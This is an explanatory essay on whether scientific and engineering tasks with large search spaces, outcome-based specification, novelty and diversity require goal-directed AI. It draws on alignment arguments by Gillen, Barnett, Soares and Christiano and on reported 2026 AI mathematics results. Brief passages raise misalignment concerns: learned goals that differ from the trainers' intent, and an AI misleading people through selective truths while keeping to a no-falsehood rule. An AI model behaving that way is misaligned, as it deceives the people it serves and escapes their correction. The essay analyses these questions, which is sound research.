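# Which Task Properties Require Goal-Directed AI

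## What the four task properties are and what "goal-directed" means

Goal-directedness is the tendency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act to bring about a particular result. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether very capable systems must be goal-directed. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argue in a January 2024 report that they must. They define "hard tasks" by four properties: a large search space, specification by outcome, novelty and diversity. They argue that an AI capable of such tasks will be approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour is well described as taking actions to achieve an outcome. The report gives their own views, not those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they worked.

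Gillen and Barnett use "hard" in a technical sense and treat hardness as a matter of degree. They have in mind work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. Many things that people find difficult don't qualify, and neither does writing fairly simple code, even though people will pay for it.

### The four properties

A task has a large search space when it takes many actions and only a tiny share of the possible action sequences succeeds. For example, a task of 50 steps with 10 options at each step has 10^50 possible sequences. If a million of them succeed, the successful share is 10^6 / 10^50, or 10^-44. A machine that tried a billion random sequences every second would need about 10^35 seconds to find a success, more than 10^17 times the age of the universe. The difficulty also depends on when the solver gets feedback. If it found out immediately whether each choice was wrong,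 it could work out the steps one at a time in at most 500 trials, but it can't do this when it finds out only at the end whether the whole sequence succeeded.

A task is outcome-oriented when people can specify it only by the result they want, because nobody knows the steps in advance. In Gillen and Barnett's example, giving someone exact instructions for making a cake specifies actions, while asking for a cake and leaving the cook to work out the steps specifies an outcome. Curing cancer is strongly outcome-oriented. A doctor could write down a success criterion today (a treatment that removes every cancer cell, spares the other cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed) but not the experiments that lead to it. Humans might still manage the task with enough effort, but whoever takes it on has to find the procedure as well as carry it out.

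Novelty means that the task requires things the AI was not trained to do. Gillen and Barnett concede that they have no precise definition, but they offer a rough scale from copying training data, through finding Go strategies nobody had seen before, to inventing special relativity from scratch. One of their historical examples is the Monte Carlo method, a way of doing complicated integrals numerically. Scientists invented it during the Manhattan Project because they needed it, and no earlier training could have covered it.

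Diversity means that the task requires a wide range of skills and involves many kinds of obstacles. The designer of a fusion rocket has to negotiate with a steel producer, test the steel, and renegotiate or change supplier if the results are poor. An advanced coding assistant will sometimes have to track down a strange hardware fault unrelated to ordinary coding. A task can have either diversity or novelty without the other. For example, a mathematician may need one wholly new idea within a familiar field, while a hotel manager may handle dozens of different problems in a month that are all familiar.

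Outcome orientation depends on what the person setting the task knows, and novelty depends on what the AI was trained on. So a task can stop being hard in this sense once somebody writes down the procedure or a later training run includes it. When a new system does something an older one couldn't, the success counts as a case of novelty only if the new system wasn't trained on it, which outsiders often can't check.

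### Long tasks that are not hard tasks

A task can be long without being hard, though people tend to use the two words interchangeably when they talk about AI. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from large language models (AI models trained to predict text) that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. Its designers split the task into single moves, had the models vote on each move until one answer led by a set margin, and discarded responses that showed signs of being unreliable.

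A tiny share of successful move sequences makes a task hard only when nobody has a rule for finding them. In this puzzle, a player nearly always has three legal moves, and only one sequence of the minimum length reaches the end position. Roughly 1 in 10^500,000 sequences of that length therefore succeeds, a far smaller share than 10^-44. But a short rule gives the right move from any position along the way. In one set-up in *LEAD* (2026), a study of the same puzzle, the model sees only the current position, with no history, and returns one move and the resulting position. Nobody needs to specify this task by its outcome, it requires one skill, and the obstacles never change.

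Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, stripped a long task down even further. They distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order) from execution (carrying the steps out), and they gave their models both the plan and all the knowledge required. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn it got one or more words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. There is nothing to search for and nothing new to learn. What the task does test is reliability. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the run, it completes a task of length H half the time where

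H ≈ ln(0.5) / ln(p).

At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, the chance of an error-free run falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes about 693. The real models did worse than they would have at constant accuracy, since their error rate rose during the run. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without reasoning first, fell below 50% within 15 turns. GPT-5, which reasoned before it answered, managed over 2,100 steps in one go. A long run may therefore reflect only consistent accuracy on a dull task, and it is weak evidence about goals until someone has checked which of the four properties the task had.

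### Three senses of "goal-directed"

The term "goal-directed" also needs a careful definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the field has no standard definition even of "agent". OpenAI's definition stresses doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses models that direct their own processes and tool use. "Goal-directed" is at least as ambiguous. A system can be goal-directed in its behaviour, in its internal workings, or in having standing goals, and an argument that establishes one of these may not establish the others.

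Nate Soares, also of MIRI, uses the behavioural sense of goal-directedness in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023). An AI "wants" an outcome, in what he calls the behaviorist sense, if it causes that outcome from many different starting setups and despite many different obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, even if they had no theory of what went on inside it. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves shows a limited form of this kind of wanting. Soares makes no claim about internal states, and he treats wanting as a matter of degree.

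He also calls the link between long-horizon success and wanting almost tautological, and on his definition it nearly is. If doing the task means reaching a result despite surprises, a system that reliably does the task reliably steers towards that result. The claim becomes contentious when people infer more from it, such as that the system steers towards results beyond the task or that it contains a goal in some stronger sense.

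MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify the behavioural sense, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese placed at random to its left or right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The measure compares predictions that assume the mouse is after the cheese, with some fixed level of competence, against predictions that assume a coin flip. The first have an average log-probability of −0.50 and the second −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders randomly scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent pursuit.

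Scores like these can mix up a model's aims with its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and estimates those capabilities separately on subtasks. Most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed. Researchers disagree about whether any such measure can be objective, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that none can.

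A system is internally goal-directed if it arrives at its behaviour by representing an outcome and working out which actions would bring it about. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a strict version of this idea, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. The paper therefore distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for.

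A system can be goal-directed in the behavioural sense but not the internal one, or the reverse. A table that stores a good reply to every tic-tac-toe position never loses, whatever the opponent does, so it passes Soares's test on a very small scale, but it contains no search and no representation of winning. A robot with a bad map may represent its destination and compute a route, yet walk into the same wall every time.

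Evidence that a system is goal-directed in the internal sense has to come from examining its internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of one agent. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through grid mazes towards a goal square, and compared its moves with the best available ones. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered some multi-step plans and a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with these findings. This is decent evidence that the model represents an outcome, but it doesn't show that the model picks its moves by comparing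 their consequences.

A standing goal is a goal that a system holds across contexts and that a new instruction does not replace. A satellite navigation device computes routes and recovers from wrong turns, but it has no standing goal because it drops the old destination when the driver enters a new one. Lassiter and Bent reproduce Chiappetta and Mahari's graded scale for AI systems, which includes this distinction. At level 2 a system maintains a goal within a single context or over a short horizon, and at level 4 it has persistent policies that carry over between contexts.

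Gillen and Barnett discuss a borderline case, a research assistant that does four hours' worth of human work at a time. They expect it to be behaviourally goal-directed for at least those four hours. They add that it would be useless for novel science unless it kept skills and knowledge from one stretch to the next, in which case its planning could extend past four hours. That may be right, but retaining knowledge is different from retaining a goal, and getting from one to the other requires a separate argument.

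### Outcomes and constraints

Gillen and Barnett also offer a formal definition, though it is a definition of a consequentialist goal and not of a goal-directed system. Write a for the early actions, s for a short run of later states of the world, and g for the goal. The goal is consequentialist if

I(a; g | s) ≤ ε.

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and ε is some small number. In words: once an observer knows the future state, the actions add almost no information about whether the AI met the goal. (The two authors introduce g as a representation inside the AI, but their own gloss treats it as success or failure, and the formula makes most sense that way.)

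A constraint, c, works the other way round. Once the observer knows the actions and the states along the way, the later outcome adds almost nothing about whether the AI kept to it:

I(s; c | a, early states) ≤ ε.

Constraints apply to how an outcome is produced, so checking them requires observing the process, as a hygiene inspector does in a kitchen. A baking judge can assess the outcome just by tasting the cake. Gillen and Barnett's examples of constraints include always acting kindly, always following a certain procedure, and the prohibition on killing. Human reflexes such as flinching and disgust are also constraints.

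Chess combines both kinds. To win, a player must reach checkmate, which is an outcome, and every move must be legal, which is a constraint. The final position isn't enough to show that the game was won, because a player can reach the same position by slipping an extra queen onto the board. The example also shows a weakness in the definition, since the line between outcome and constraint depends on what the observer counts as the state of the world. If the state included a full record of the moves, legality would be a fact about the state, and the constraint would become part of the outcome.

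Most real assignments also combine a desired outcome with constraints. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "task contract", fixed before an agent starts work, that records the desired outcome, non-goals, limits and the agent's authority. Gillen and Barnett claim that outcomes drive the problem-solving, often within constraints, and they explicitly deny that a powerful AI must pursue its outcomes by any means necessary. They worry that simple constraints fail under pressure. For example, an AI forbidden to state falsehoods can still mislead by choosing which truths to reveal. A reviewer of Soares's post is more hopeful, arguing that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as people do, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict. The behavioural definition allows this, so even if being capable of hard tasks makes an AI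 goal-directed, it doesn't follow from that alone that the AI is ruthless.

### Policies, run-time planning and outcome-based training

A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to its next action. In the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, the policy gives the probability that the agent moves up, down, left or right from each square. A policy can work by any mechanism. The tic-tac-toe table is a policy, and so is a program that examines thousands of continuations before every move. Calling something a policy therefore doesn't presuppose that it is goal-directed.

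Unlike the table, the program plans at run time, which means it works out what to do after meeting the situation instead of using a response fixed in training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, whereas the best chess and Go programs of the time combined learned rules of thumb with an explicit search through future moves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, places systems on a spectrum from those that plan once, committing to a full plan before acting, through those that plan a step, look at the result and plan again, to those that search over several possible continuations. According to the survey, a system's place on the spectrum depends more on how uncertain its environment is than on how sophisticated its model is. A complete plan works well if the world at step 40 still looks as it did when the agent made the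 plan. In large projects it usually doesn't, and Gillen and Barnett's argument from diverse and novel obstacles relies on this.

In outcome-based training, a system attempts a task many times, a checker scores only the final result of each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make whatever preceded a high score more likely. Process-based feedback instead rewards each step for how good it looks to a judge. Neither method writes a goal into the network directly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and both would earn the same scores in training. The difference would show in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Soares argues that an AI that performs well on long-horizon problems must be robustly pursuing some target, but that the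 target need not be the one its trainers chose.

### What the task demands and what training produces

If every AI able to do large-scale novel science turned out to be goal-directed, there could be two explanations. The task might require goal-directedness, so that any system that succeeds will steer towards outcomes, however people built it. Or the usual way of training for the task might produce goal-directedness, in which case a system built another way might do the science without the goals. Gillen and Barnett make both sorts of claim. They make a claim about the task when they call approximate consequentialism a necessary consequence of the capacity to solve hard tasks. Their argument that the resulting goals will probably be the wrong ones relies on current training methods, and they say that a safer system is not impossible in principle.

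The demand claim also needs a limit on which solvers count. Hubinger and colleagues remark that a model which independently stores the right output for every input will never be an optimizer. With unlimited storage and someone to fill in the entries, a lookup table like this could perform any task, so no task would demand internal goal-directedness. The claim has content only if it is limited to systems that people could build with realistic amounts of computation and without already knowing the answers.

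Different evidence bears on each claim. One buildable system that did hard tasks without being goal-directed would refute the demand claim, but it wouldn't show what ordinary training tends to produce. If a hundred language models all became goal-directed under outcome-based training, that would be strong evidence about that kind of training but rather weak evidence about systems built in other ways.

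## Why novel science and large engineering projects serve as the threshold

People who claim that hard tasks require goal-directedness usually use a big scientific or engineering project as their example of a hard task. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) treat the ability to do such projects as the defining capability of powerful AI. They assume that somebody builds an AI with this ability and that people try to use it for this kind of work, and they ask what else would have to be true of it. They don't argue that somebody will build it by a certain date.

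A test score is much less useful for this kind of reasoning, because a model can do well on thousands of exam questions without ever meeting an obstacle that nobody foresaw. Nobody could cure cancer without meeting such obstacles. Gillen and Barnett point out that some of the work in such projects can run in parallel but much of it can't, because early discoveries determine what the later steps are. So any AI that can do the whole project, whatever its design, must be able to work for a long time, learn from surprises and change its plans. The dispute is over whether it must also be goal-directed.

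Scores also depend on the quality of the test. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found that only 12 were real physics errors. A leading model had scored around 32% on one benchmark. It solved 94.4% of the 54 problems that remained after the audit, though this figure allows four attempts per problem and isn't directly comparable with the old one.

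People tend to stop counting a test once a machine passes it. *El test de Einstein* (2026), a column in the newspaper El País, complains that this happened with chess, Go and poker in turn. A cure for cancer would be harder to dismiss, since people want it for its own sake. The drawback is that nobody can observe an AI passing this threshold until it is already very powerful.

### The main proposals

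Gillen and Barnett's two main examples are the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce the atomic bomb, and the search for a cure for cancer, on which thousands of people have already spent decades. They also list the Human Genome Project, the Apollo Program, the development of quantum mechanics and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Only the proof required no laboratories, suppliers or machinery.

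They also count useful alignment research as a hard task. The AI would have to perform or speed up human research output 30-fold, so that a decade of research takes four months. The goal of the research is to build a more powerful AI that people can be confident will do what they direct it to do, without irreversibly disempowering humanity. Gillen and Barnett expect this to take new mathematics, experiments to validate it, and large-scale software engineering.

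A speed-up that large leaves people very little to do. Suppose they still do a share h of the work at their old pace. Even if the AI does everything else instantly, the project can't go faster than 1/h times the old rate. A doubling is therefore possible while people do half the work themselves, but a 30-fold speed-up requires h to be at most 1/30, or about 3.3%. Unless many more people share what remains, they can't review every step or make most of the decisions. This makes the 30-fold figure a much better sign of autonomous work than a modest speed-up, which people could get from good tools while deciding everything themselves. (The two authors say that their main argument doesn't rely on alignment research being hard.)

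Soares sets his threshold more loosely. His examples of tasks that AI wasn't good at in 2023 are "novel large-scale engineering projects" and writing a long book series with lots of foreshadowing.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, proposed a similar threshold in 2021 for a different purpose. He wanted to know when AI might change the course of history, so he focused on AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advance. He thought something narrower than general intelligence might be enough, so his threshold leaves open whether one agent pursuing a goal does the work or many tools each do part of it.

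Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives the example of a task that sounds much smaller: putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, though not at the molecular level. Nobody knows how to do this, and an AI would probably have to invent a good deal of biotechnology first. The strawberries would change almost nothing in the world, but finding a way to make them could involve as many unforeseen obstacles as a project with far larger effects.

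### Five tasks compared

Few tasks have all four properties to a high degree. The ratings below are rough judgements of each task as an AI developer would face it today.

| Task | Large search space | Outcome-oriented | Novel | Diverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winning a chess game | High | High | Low: new positions, familiar rules | Low |
| Predicting a protein's structure | Mixed: many possible shapes, but no long series of actions | High | Low to medium: new proteins, a familiar kind of problem | Low |
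| Solving an open mathematical problem | High | High | Medium to high: depends on whether known methods are enough | Low to medium |
| Porting a large codebase to another language | Medium: many actions, but frequent feedback | Medium: the old program settles most details | Low | Medium |
| Curing cancer | High | High | High | High |

Specialised programs handle both chess and protein structure prediction, so a large space of possibilities and a clearly specified result aren't enough to make a task hard in Gillen and Barnett's sense. Porting a codebase is closer to ordinary engineering. The programmer may have to deal with build tools, memory errors and missing libraries, but the old program is a detailed description of what the new one must do, and its tests reveal mistakes early.

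Open problems in mathematics are the hardest case to place on either side of a sharp threshold. The only way to specify the task is to state the theorem, and a proof can run to hundreds of pages in which one wrong step ruins the argument. Some problems also need ideas that nobody has had. But mathematics mostly lacks the fourth property, because a mathematician doesn't have to wait for a cell culture to grow or find out that a supplier has delivered the wrong steel.

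### Withholding a discovery from the AI

Several researchers have proposed testing for novelty by hiding a known discovery from an AI and seeing whether the AI makes it again, which is quicker than waiting years for a large project. Soares suggested training a model only on data up to 1990, or otherwise removing everything written by his own intellectual community, and then asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He wanted to see whether it would propose something like the indirect answers that later writers gave, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. To arrive at these ideas unaided, the model would first have to notice that naming the right goal directly is very difficult.

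Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a physics version of this threshold in early 2026. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, "that would be AGI", or artificial general intelligence, he told an audience, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. According to *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the bar is too high because Einstein was an exception among humans. Musk's objection is reasonable when applied to the label "AGI", because failure would show only that a system is less capable than Einstein at this kind of discovery, and nearly everyone who has worked on a large engineering project would fail too.

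*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader form of the test that covers breakthroughs such as evolution and quantum mechanics. The people running it turn down any requested experiment that would have been impossible at the time. Allowing experiments is useful because real discoveries usually depend on choosing what to measure as well as on thinking about what others have measured.

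*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity to argue that language models lack a way to invent new explanations. Einstein had very little data that conflicted with Newton, mainly a small shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had blamed the shift on an undiscovered planet, and Zahavy expects an AI that learns by reducing its prediction errors to do the same. He concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, as The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains. So the result of Hassabis's test would depend heavily on the wording of the question. A prompt that asked what would follow if acceleration and gravity were indistinguishable would give the model the main idea.

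Some developers have started to build the models that such a test needs. GPT-1905 has 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained on about 40 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1905, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*. A related model had a cutoff of 1900. Its developers then trained it to reason about why nineteenth-century physics fails, using observations that contradict it, such as the photoelectric effect. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 for this version on the developers' physics evaluation and notes that a later version does better. This is still some way from independent discovery, because the developers knew which observations would turn out to matter and, by training the model on them, passed on some of what physicists learned after 1900.

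*Introducing talkie* describes a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Willison notes on his blog that its developers mention Hassabis's question among their research aims. But general relativity was already 15 years old by 1930, so talkie can't take the 1911 test and would have to be tested on a later discovery.

Even with a strict cutoff, later text can get into the training data, for example through a scan with the wrong date or a modern preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for this using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The developers measured the probability the model assigned to a description of each event and asked it to recall the event. If the model can correctly answer questions about events after its cutoff, later text has got in. Scale is also a problem, because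 today's leading models are trained on trillions of tokens and much less text survives from before 1911. If a small model trained on old books fails, that is weak evidence about what a modern model could do with the same knowledge.

Other tests avoid historical training. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the vocabulary of the field, so that a model can't simply recognise the question, though it has still read the answer somewhere. Wolf suggests using a discovery so recent that the model can't know it. *InquiTree* (2026) applied much the same idea to ordinary papers, and found that agents did worse on research published after their training cutoffs than on earlier research. But the test pool contained only 30 papers, and the models included DeepSeek-R1, which dates from January 2025, so the result may not hold for the systems of late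 2026.

### Open mathematics in 2026

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found existing papers, which made it useful for searching the literature but didn't produce anything new. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

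OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of one of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, followed by the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Around 10,000 agents worked on it together, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that developing the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

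On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial product. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to the company, almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. So these proofs didn't require an agent that keeps a project going for months, though they may have required goal-directedness of some other kind.

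*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. If the 63% figure is correct, the model fully solved about 234 of them, or just under 6%. The true rate could be higher because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures too. They might show whether the model tends to fail on problems that known methods can't solve.

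The number of correct results is still uncertain. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that no computer had checked.

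A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the problem mathematicians care about. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

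OpenAI next claimed that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee members don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't released. The proof doesn't address the second half of the prize problem.

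The Yang–Mills result is also relevant to novelty, because the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, but he sees no similar starting point for the second half of the problem. On his account, the AI did an enormous amount of skilled work following an existing approach.

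One of the October results seems to fit this pattern too. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues call this unprecedented if true, but they rate its originality low because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Reconciling methods that experts had failed to reconcile is still new mathematics, but it falls short of inventing a field, which is closer to the top of Gillen and Barnett's novelty scale.

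It isn't always clear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model generated these questions itself, according to Infobae's November report, and OpenAI didn't reply when the magazine asked. If they're right, the model was choosing outcomes as well as reaching them. fraza.ua's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* describes a contrasting case, reported in December, in which outside researchers found that one of OpenAI's proofs also settled a harder problem about the complexity of Boolean circuits. Nobody had given the model that problem as its main aim, and people recognised the result's importance only after publication.

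### Science outside mathematics

Progress in mathematics doesn't carry over directly to a cure for cancer. A valid proof settles a mathematical question, but Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that a physical theory can be consistent and still be wrong about the world. Scientific projects therefore need measurements, which mathematics doesn't require and which may be slow, expensive or misleading.

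AI does very well on the parts of physics that resemble mathematics. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that some of its disagreements with the official solutions were due to the experts' mistakes. In another trial, a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a draft paper together. They finished it within hours, but people took weeks to check it, so the whole project sped up far less than the writing did, as the 1/h limit predicts.

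Some laboratories have also given AI control of equipment. At Yale, Claude chooses the shapes of laser pulses, fires them at a rubidium atom and collects the data. In a single night, it can do what would take a person a week. This is real experimental work, with results the model can't predict. But people built the apparatus and limited what could go wrong. John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult, but says it's "not clear yet" whether it can run research from end to end. His distinction closely matches the one between the third and fifth rows of the table.

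### Christiano's request for a named task

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought Soares's threshold was too vague to be evidence of anything. In the comments on Soares's post, he asked for an example of a task that AI systems won't be able to do before they start to "want" things, and at what point Soares would change his mind. He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the Moon, and that Soares would still be making the same argument after AI had made research and development ten times faster. He said that AI was already succeeding at longer and longer tasks, and that this should count as some evidence against Soares's view. He also dismissed the example of a book series with foreshadowing, because a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then add the hints.

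Another commenter answered with Soares's proposal of a model trained on data up to 1990. This names a task, and somebody could in principle run the test. But Soares had suggested it in a different discussion, and it tests for one deep insight rather than the ability to carry out a long project. The commenter also thought that existing models fell so far short that their progress was hardly evidence about wanting. This only partly answers Christiano, who asked what to conclude from the systems that come before the one that passes.

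A second defender gave up the idea of a sharp threshold. He said that language models already want things to some degree when people give them suitable prompts and software for acting in a loop, and that later systems will do so more. This fits Soares's claim that wanting comes in degrees. Christiano replied that arguments about AI risk depend on a kind of wanting that a new prompt can't change.

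One critic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that blind judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others objected that nobody had defined "tool-like", which was the point in dispute. He suggested asking a random sample of AI and alignment researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things, and leaving the bet unresolved if the answer was unclear. Such a poll is crude, but without some agreed measure of wanting, people can't test whether a task requires goal-directed AI, even if they specify the task precisely.

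The mathematical results of 2026 make Christiano's request more pressing, because Gillen and Barnett's list of comparable projects includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Leech and colleagues put at least three of the October results at the level of a Fields Medal. If those proofs hold up, either an AI has already done a hard task, or proving a great theorem was never quite hard in the technical sense because it isn't diverse enough. The second reading fits Gillen and Barnett's definition better, but a defender who adopts it only after the AI has succeeded is moving the threshold, as Christiano predicted. The results also provide little evidence of whether the model was internally goal-directed, since OpenAI has published summaries of its reasoning for only ten of them.

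## Whether outcome orientation and large search spaces require goal-directed behaviour

If outcome orientation and a large search space were enough to require goal-directedness, any AI that proved great theorems would have to be goal-directed, even though mathematics isn't very diverse. The argument from outcome orientation comes from Gillen and Barnett, and the argument from large search spaces comes mostly from Soares. Their critics accept much of both arguments and mainly dispute which sense of "goal-directed" the arguments support.

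### From the task's specification to the solver

Split into steps, Gillen and Barnett's argument in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows in advance which actions will lead to success.
2. People can therefore describe success only by its result.
3. The AI nevertheless achieves the result reliably, even when it meets obstacles that nobody foresaw.
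4. So it must have some means of recognising actions that lead to the result.
5. It can't have memorised a strategy for every obstacle, so it must work out some strategies on the spot.
6. Pursuing the result is therefore a good description of its behaviour.

The argument begins with facts about the task and about what people know, and it ends with a claim about the AI. The change happens at step 3, which assumes that the AI succeeds reliably. Without that assumption, the specification of a task implies nothing about whoever attempts it. (The claim about memorising depends on how many kinds of obstacle there are, so it belongs with novelty and diversity, as does a related argument about the computing cost of preparing for all of them.)

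A person locked out of a safe can tell a locksmith only the result they want, because they don't know how to open it. The locksmith may still follow a familiar routine without working anything out. Likewise, an AI might have learned a procedure in training that the person instructing it doesn't know. The argument that outcome-oriented tasks require goal-directed behaviour is much stronger when the AI doesn't know the procedure either, but then the task is also novel.

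The requirement to recognise successful actions is also quite loose. Suppose a robot drips 100,000 compounds onto dishes of cancer cells and a camera records which cells die. This setup meets the requirement, although it identifies success only after each test and nothing in it predicts which compound will work. Soares thinks it plausible that an enormous amount of fast trial and error could cure cancer. This concession is significant because a cure for cancer is one of Gillen and Barnett's two main examples.

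Trial and error works only if successes are common enough to find by chance. If one compound in 50,000 kills the cells, the robot should find about two. If one sequence of actions in 10^44 succeeds, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task, blind testing is hopeless. An outcome-oriented task with such a large search space therefore also requires the solver to have some way to tell promising actions from bad ones before the final result comes in.

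One way to find actions that achieve a desired result is to predict where each action would lead and compare the predictions with that result, which makes the solver internally goal-directed. Another is to use rules of thumb tuned by training or experience, such as a mathematician's feeling that a certain lemma will be useful. Such rules can be very effective, as chess networks that play well without search show. Gillen and Barnett conclude only that the AI behaves as if it were pursuing the outcome, so they don't need to say which method it uses. They expect its internal workings to be messy, like those of humans.

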